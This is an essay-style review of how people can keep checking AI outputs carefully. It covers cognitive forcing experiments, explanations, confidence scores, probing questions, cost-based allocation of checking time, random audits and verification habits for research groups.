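People have given up many skills to machines with little regret. Few can take a square root by hand, and few programmers write the elementary instructions that a processor carries out. *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) reports, from interviews and a survey, that developers liked learning new things faster with AI, although many also worried about gaps in their knowledge. One developer compared AI to calculators, which is a fair comparison. If AI saves a biologist the weeks she would have spent learning to draw graphs in Python, she may well do better biology.

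Calculators are almost always right, however, and people kept the skill they needed to notice a mistake. Suppose someone multiplies 48 by 52 and the display shows 24,960 because she pressed an extra key. She can tell the answer is wrong without long multiplication if she knows that 50 times 50 is 2,500. So losing a skill is safe if something else would reveal the tool's mistakes, such as a rough estimate, another program or an obvious failure, but risky if the person's own judgement is the last check.

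By this test, a programmer can forget the exact wording of a command, because the program won't run if it's wrong, but she still needs to know how to tell whether code that runs does the right thing. A mathematician with a Lean proof can skip the routine steps but has to know whether the formal statement says what it should. A curl maintainer needs to know who controls each input, since that determines whether a bug is dangerous. If a doctor's AI is always on and finds nearly everything, the doctor's unaided detection matters less than what the two find together, but patients still depend on the doctor's ability to spot growths unaided if the AI is sometimes off or misses certain kinds.

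The hardest objection to treating only the skill of checking as essential is that people may have to do the work themselves to learn how to check it. Bainbridge thought that understanding comes from doing the work and seeing the results, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers seem to have learned to find errors by making them. If that is generally true, a firm that lets AI write all its code will eventually run short of people who can review it. The two programmers who let the AI write the code and then questioned it about what it had written scored 86 percent, so perhaps careful reading can replace writing, but two people are too few to show that. A better test would train one group of beginners by having them write code and another by having them find faults in AI-written code, then give both groups the same programs with hidden errors a year later.

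## Ways of working that keep human judgement active

People who know how to check an AI's work don't always do it. Fees, quotas and pauses can limit how much work reaches them, but somebody still has to judge the work that does. Researchers have tried to keep that person thinking by changing when and how an AI tool shows its answer. The best-supported method is to make people think about the problem before they see the answer. Explanations help under some conditions, and the results for confidence scores and for questions about the AI's work are mixed. Much of the advice for research groups is supported only by indirect evidence, though some is still sensible.

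### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its answer. Doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses before a diagnosis for the same reason. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions of the idea with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI got the ingredient wrong in a quarter of the meals.

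In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and the reasons for it immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or first give their own answer, which they could then change. The table shows their percentage scores for picking out the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
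| Right, all meals | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64 | 48 |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the right answer when the AI was wrong. But people who used the forcing designs still did much worse than people without AI, so forcing reduced over-reliance without removing it. The three designs did not differ significantly.

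Accuracy across all the meals hardly changed, because people also rejected some good advice. When the AI was right, the averages imply that people were right about 67 percent of the time with forcing and 72 percent without it.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked these designs slightly less, but that difference could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a firm shouldn't choose between such designs based on staff preference.

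Forcing may also be least helpful to the people who need it most. On the full task, which included finding the best replacement, accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy thinking hard, but only from 3 to 6 percent among the others, an increase that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking out the ingredient to replace.

The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists cognitive forcing among the methods that have worked in experiments. Two newer trials are less encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians diagnosed cases with a customised chatbot that gave either a first or a second opinion. They scored higher than clinicians using conventional resources, by 9.9 points when the AI went first and 6.8 points when it went second. The difference between the two orders could be chance, but it doesn't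 support the idea that the doctor should always go first. The results are overall diagnostic scores, so they show little about what happened when the AI was wrong.

*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether early effort helps people check AI text later. In the study, 398 people wrote a short essay on the four-day working week. One group had a chatbot that would produce text from the start. Another had a chatbot that only gave guidance until the essay contained a position and an argument for it. Everyone then judged, without AI help, eight AI-written passages about the essay's sources, half of which contained a planted error.

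The group that had to contribute first did not catch significantly more errors than the group with the ordinary chatbot, but they checked the passages faster, in 17.4 minutes on average compared with 22.2. They had spent almost five minutes longer on the essay, so the total time was the same. They also reported more effort, though not more frustration, and copied less from the AI. Its exact words made up 27 percent of their essays, compared with 47 percent in the ordinary chatbot group.

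Su and colleagues suggest that people who had worked out an argument understood the sources better and could check faster. This is plausible, but people who wrote without AI had also worked out their own arguments, and they took 21 minutes. The guiding chatbot may account for part of the difference. Another group received the writing feature after the same delays, regardless of what they had written, and took 20.3 minutes, which suggests that waiting alone doesn't explain the result. That comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited this group separately and a timer fault kept the feature from 14 of its 94 members.

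### Explanations that expose a mistake

An explanation helps people check an AI's answer only if reading it is easier than solving the problem themselves. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze as a line that went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

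The line made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the line followed fewer wrong answers. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, because people had to trace them through the maze themselves. In one version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody followed a wrong answer. Only 15 people tried that version, so the true rate is probably not zero.

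People also followed fewer wrong answers when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, which is consistent with the effect of reward and feedback that Shaw and Nave found. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

The maze experiments tested explanations under favourable conditions, because every wrong answer came with a visibly impossible route. But an LLM can give a plausible argument for a wrong answer, so people should ask it for something they can test instead of a justification. If an AI gives a charity's transport spending as $84,000, a list of the invoices it added up is much more useful than a paragraph about its method.

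### Confidence scores and probing questions

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right, for example if 80 of every 100 answers marked as 80 percent certain are correct. But calibrated scores don't always show which answers to check. An AI that is right 80 percent of the time and marks every answer as 80 percent certain is perfectly calibrated, yet its scores give a person no reason to check one answer before another. Suppose it instead marks half of its answers as 98 percent certain and half as 62 percent certain, and both figures are accurate. In 100 answers, 19 of the 20 errors would be in the less certain half, so a person could find nearly all of them by checking only those 50 answers.

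Even a good confidence score helps only if it changes what people do. In one of the ordinary designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested, the AI stated its confidence whenever it was unsure, but people did not do significantly better than with an explanation alone.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tried other ways of making people cautious. Their 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in a jar. They first answered alone, then revisited their answers after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Some received plain advice. Others received advice with a warning to verify it, advice with highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high, or guidance that left them to work out the answer.

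These measures reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people follow the AI's advice less often, even when it was good. Only the warning made people better at choosing between their own answer and the AI's, and only on the logic questions. Withholding the AI's answer made people stick to their own correct answers more often, but they took significantly longer.

Highlighting had the least effect, perhaps because it is easy to misread. It marks words where the model might have written something else, and readers could mistake these for possible errors. A model can give "big" and "large" similar probabilities, yet give a wrong number a high probability. Everyone in the experiment answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the results show what these measures add to cognitive forcing. The measures might do more for people who see the AI's answer straight away.

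A tool can also show people questions about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

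In their abstract, Ghosh and colleagues present the questions about assumptions as the most effective way to reduce over-reliance. In the results, however, people who answered these questions significantly outperformed only the group that got the what-if questions, not the group that got no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging the work correctly than the group without questions.

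Oddly, the adjusted analysis reverses the order of all four groups and makes the flawed plans look easier to judge than the sound ones, the opposite of the unadjusted results. The researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. If so, the questions did help, but until somebody settles this, the trial is poor evidence either way. Participants gave the highest helpfulness ratings to the two sets of questions together, although the group that got both was not significantly more accurate than the group that got none.

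An AI can also argue against a person's view. The chatbot in *From Tool to Teammate* combined its own opinion with the clinician's and added critiques. Clinicians diagnosed better with it than with conventional resources. The critiques may have contributed, but this comparison can't separate their effect from that of the chatbot's other help.

### Dividing up the time for checking

Nobody can apply these methods to everything an AI produces. A simple rule is to examine an output when

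chance of an error × loss it would cause × chance of catching it > cost of the check

Suppose a hospital team is writing a paper about a new painkiller for use after knee surgery. An AI has summarised the literature, analysed the patient data and drafted a claim that the usual dose is safe for people with weak kidneys. The team has ten hours of expert time for checking, at $100 an hour. The table shows the team's guesses. Each hour spent on an output has the same chance of catching an error that earlier hours missed.

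| | Literature summary | Data analysis | Clinical claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| Loss if it gets through | $4,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance that an hour catches it | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Value of the first hour | $600 | $1,200 | $2,000 |
| Hours assigned | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Value of the last hour assigned | $600 | $588 | $655 |

The data analysis has a 20 percent chance of containing an error that would cost $20,000, and an hour of checking has a 30 percent chance of catching it, so the first hour saves $1,200 on average. The second saves only $840, because the first may already have caught the error. The team spends each hour on the output where it saves the most, so six of the ten hours go to the claim, which is the least likely to be wrong. This avoids about $10,600 in losses on average. If the team divided the hours by error rate instead, with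 five on the summary, four on the analysis and one on the claim, it would avoid only about $6,200.

By the same rule, 24 hours of checking would be worthwhile. A team with only ten hours should ask for more time or remove most of the risk by leaving the clinical claim out of the paper.

The chance of catching an error depends on who looks for it. If the team's statistician knows nothing about kidneys, she is very unlikely to find an error in the clinical claim even in six hours, and the team should ask a pharmacist. The team also has to count harm to patients in the loss from a missed error. People in the maze experiments weighed their effort against their own bonus, and a tired researcher may do the same unless the team has agreed on the figures beforehand.

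The best division of time depends heavily on these guesses, and few teams could say whether the clinical claim's chance of being wrong is closer to 1 percent or 5 percent. If it were 1 percent instead of 5, the best division would be two hours for the summary, five for the analysis and three for the claim.

### Random audits

A team can estimate the error rate among AI outputs that nobody has examined by checking a random sample of them. Suppose a marine laboratory uses AI to identify plankton in 5,000 microscope images a month, and its staff check the 500 that the AI marks as doubtful. The staff can infer little about the other 4,500 from the errors they find, because the 500 were selected for being doubtful. So they also check 100 of the others at random and find four misidentified. Their best estimate is that 4 percent of the 4,500, or 180 images, are misidentified.

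With such a small sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 450. If they checked 400 images and found 16 wrong, the range would narrow to about 100 to 290. The narrower range could decide whether the laboratory checks every image. Suppose a wrong image causes $10 of extra work later, and a check costs 80 cents and catches 90 percent of errors. Checking every image is then worthwhile only if more than about 9 percent are wrong. The larger sample would rule out an error rate that high, but the smaller one doesn't quite.

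This is ordinary sampling, so the case for it depends on the auditors noticing errors rather than on how people react to AI. The laboratory could test the auditors by slipping in a few images with known mistakes. If they catch eight out of ten of those, the sample in which they found four errors probably contained about five.

Audits are a poor way to find rare but dangerous mistakes. If one output in 1,000 contains such a mistake, a random sample of 100 will include none of them about nine times in ten. The hospital team should therefore check its dosing claim directly, even if the AI has done well in past audits.

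### Habits for research groups

In *How useful is AI for research?*, the physicist Hsu (2026) recommends separating generation from verification. He published a paper whose main idea came from GPT-5, but AI models have also sent him on "wild goose chases" into distant subfields. He has the AI produce a derivation in one session and asks for a sceptical check in another, often using several checkers and sometimes different kinds of model. The second session starts without the conversation that led to the derivation, so it is less likely to repeat the first one's assumptions.

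Hsu's advice comes from his own practice, but he also cites a test by Huang and Yang. Their system, which had models repeatedly check and revise their work, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Without it, the same models typically solved one. Some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts rather than the separation, and the test involved no human checkers. The idea still makes sense for people, because someone who has spent an afternoon developing an argument with a chatbot may have trouble doubting it. A colleague who hasn't seen the conversation should check the result.

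Writing down the expected result before asking the AI is a version of answering first. The engineer with the footbridge, for example, could note her own estimate of the steel. The cognitive forcing experiments support this only indirectly, because people in them gave full answers to short questions, not rough expectations. A researcher who treats her expectation as the truth may also reject a real discovery, so a mismatch should lead her to check both the analysis and her own reasoning.

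Groups should also trace each important claim to its source. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people trust right and wrong suggestions alike, while sources encouraged them to accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. This fits the maze results, since looking up a passage is often much easier than judging an argument. But somebody has to read the cited passage, because a real reference can be attached to a claim it doesn't support, as the First Proof referees found.

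*Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Eren and Perez, 2025) proposes that papers list what AI did and name the people responsible for supervising it. It also proposes that journals forbid reviewers and editors from leaving final decisions to AI. If three colleagues each assume that another has checked the analysis, perhaps nobody has, and naming one person prevents that. This is a policy proposal, not the result of a trial, but it has some indirect support, because people checked more carefully when the maze bonus was larger and they had more to lose. The named person also needs the time to check and the authority to stop publication, because otherwise naming them only determines who will be blamed.

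Doing some training without AI is meant to protect the skill that all the other habits depend on. The evidence that people learn less when AI does the work is fairly strong, at least over short periods. It supports unaided practice more strongly for beginners than for experts, and it doesn't show how much practice is enough. An AI tutor that gives hints may also protect learning, as a middle option between full AI help and none.

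Doing some analyses without AI need not take much extra time. If an analysis takes a trainee ten hours alone and four with AI, doing every fifth one alone raises the average from 4 hours to 5.2. The trainee can compare her unaided analysis with the AI's, which also gives her practice in finding mistakes. A laboratory that tries this should occasionally test trainees with planted errors to see whether the extra hours are helping.

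### When the extra effort is worth it

These practices use up some of the time that people save by using AI. A 30-second wait per decision adds more than eight hours over 1,000 decisions. Some people also dislike the interruption. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), designers worked with AI output that was deliberately left unfinished so that they had to develop it themselves. Some called this "liberating" and "like a game", while others felt that it only slowed them down.

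Working without AI first can be the wrong choice for someone in a hurry. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to an LLM improved critical thinking under time pressure but could harm it when people had enough time.

Friction may also lower accuracy when the AI is very good. In the meal experiment, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by roughly 5 when the AI was right. If the same effects held for an AI that is wrong 5 percent of the time, people would avoid about 10 mistakes and make about 48 new ones in 1,000 decisions. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if following a wrong answer did more than five times as much damage as rejecting a right one. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate and could be partly chance, but a firm should still measure both effects before it adds friction to a reliable tool.

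The objection is therefore right about most everyday uses. If an AI writes a script to rename 300 photographs, the owner will see at once whether it worked, and can restore the old names from a backup. Making her write down her own solution first would waste her time. The objection is much weaker when errors are costly and hard to see. A wrong dose for people with weak kidneys looks as plausible as the right one, and the error may go unnoticed until a patient becomes ill.

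Thinking first may also save time later, as it did for Su and colleagues' participants, who finished both tasks as quickly as the people with the ordinary chatbot. They worked for a single session of about an hour. The saving could be larger in a longer project, because a mistake takes much less time to fix if people notice it before they start an experiment than after the experiment has failed.
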